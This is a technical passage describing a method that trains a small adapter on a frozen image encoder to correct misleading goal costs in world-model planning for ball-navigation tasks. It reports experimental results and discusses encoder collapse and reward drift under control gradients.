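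Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, examined this failure and repaired it without retraining the encoder. Their planner uses a frozen I-JEPA encoder. In DotWall, a ball has to pass through a doorway between two rooms. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, its image looks almost like the goal image, so the cost is low even though the ball still has a long way to go. Moving toward the doorway may raise the cost at first. If a planner predicts only a few steps ahead, its predictions include this rise but not the later fall, so the ball stays in the wrong room.

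Their remedy, published in November 2026, is a small residual adapter A, which starts out leaving every feature unchanged. It transforms both sets of features just before the planner compares them:

adapted cost = average of (A(ẑ_T) − A(z_goal))²

The predictor still receives the original features, so its predictions remain as accurate as before.

The adapter could have learned from the true length of the shortest route, but for many robot tasks no one knows how to calculate such a measure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used the order of events instead. If an attempt reached the goal, its later images should generally be closer to the goal than its earlier ones. For each such pair the loss is

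ordering loss = max(0, m + cost of later image − cost of earlier image)

where m is a small margin. Suppose m is 0.1. If the earlier image costs 0.5 and the later one 0.6, the loss is 0.2. Once the later cost falls to 0.4 or below, the loss is zero. An adapter that gave every image the same features would make both costs zero and pay the full 0.1 on every pair, so the margin also discourages collapse.

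This only works if the robot reaches the goal sometimes. The original cost is usually reliable close to the goal, so training starts there and moves outward:

1. Start the ball in a small square around each of 12 goals and plan with the original cost.
2. Collect pairs of images from the successful attempts, leaving out loops where the ball returned to an earlier position. Add some pairs from failed attempts, ranking images higher if they resemble images on successful routes.
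3. Train the adapter on all the pairs so far, then plan with the new cost. Do this three times.
4. Widen the square and repeat. After eight sizes, the starts cover both rooms.

The final test used goals that the adapter had not trained on, with the same starts, predictor and search settings for both costs.

| Test | Original cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all 50 trials | 54% | 98% |
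| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all 50 trials | 82% | 96% |
| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

PointMaze is a U-shaped corridor where the ball may have to move away from the goal before moving toward it. In both environments, most of the gain came from trials that needed a detour, which is where the original cost should fail.

The team then moved the wall and the doorway to four new positions. For pairs of ball positions, they checked whether the one with the shorter legal route to the goal also had the lower cost. It did in 71.9% of pairs with the original cost and 85.8% with the adapted one, where guessing would give 50%. For positions across the wall from the goal, agreement rose from 48.5% to 77.1%. The adapter had evidently learned something general about walls and doorways. The team did not run the planner on these layouts, so the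 effect on success there is unknown.

The method requires a way to detect when an attempt has succeeded and a way to start the robot at chosen distances from the goal. It took 6,121 attempts for a ball with two coordinates. An arm with seven joints and several objects on the table has far more possible starting points, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos expect the number of attempts to grow quickly with each added dimension.

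### No control gradient reaches these encoders

The adapter learns from the results of the robot's own behaviour, so its training objective is close to a control objective. By design, each round of training also gives the same scene a new goal cost. This drift does less harm than in reinforcement learning because the planner has no critic trained on old costs, and the adapter stays fixed while the ball is moving.

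The encoders receive no such signal. DINOv2 and I-JEPA stay frozen, while PLDM and LeWorldModel learn from prediction and from loss terms that prevent collapse. During planning, the search changes only the actions, not the weights. Stable training under these conditions doesn't show that an encoder can safely learn from rewards or values. MPAIL2's encoder was also stable when it learned only from prediction, but it collapsed in most runs when Han and colleagues let control gradients reach it.

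Adding SIGReg to such a system might well prevent the collapse, because its penalty applies whatever other losses are present, but it would not prevent reward drift. SIGReg depends only on the overall distribution of the features, not on which image has which features. Swapping two images' features would swap their distances to the goal but leave the penalty unchanged. A control loss could therefore keep changing which scenes count as close to the goal while the features stayed spread out as SIGReg requires.
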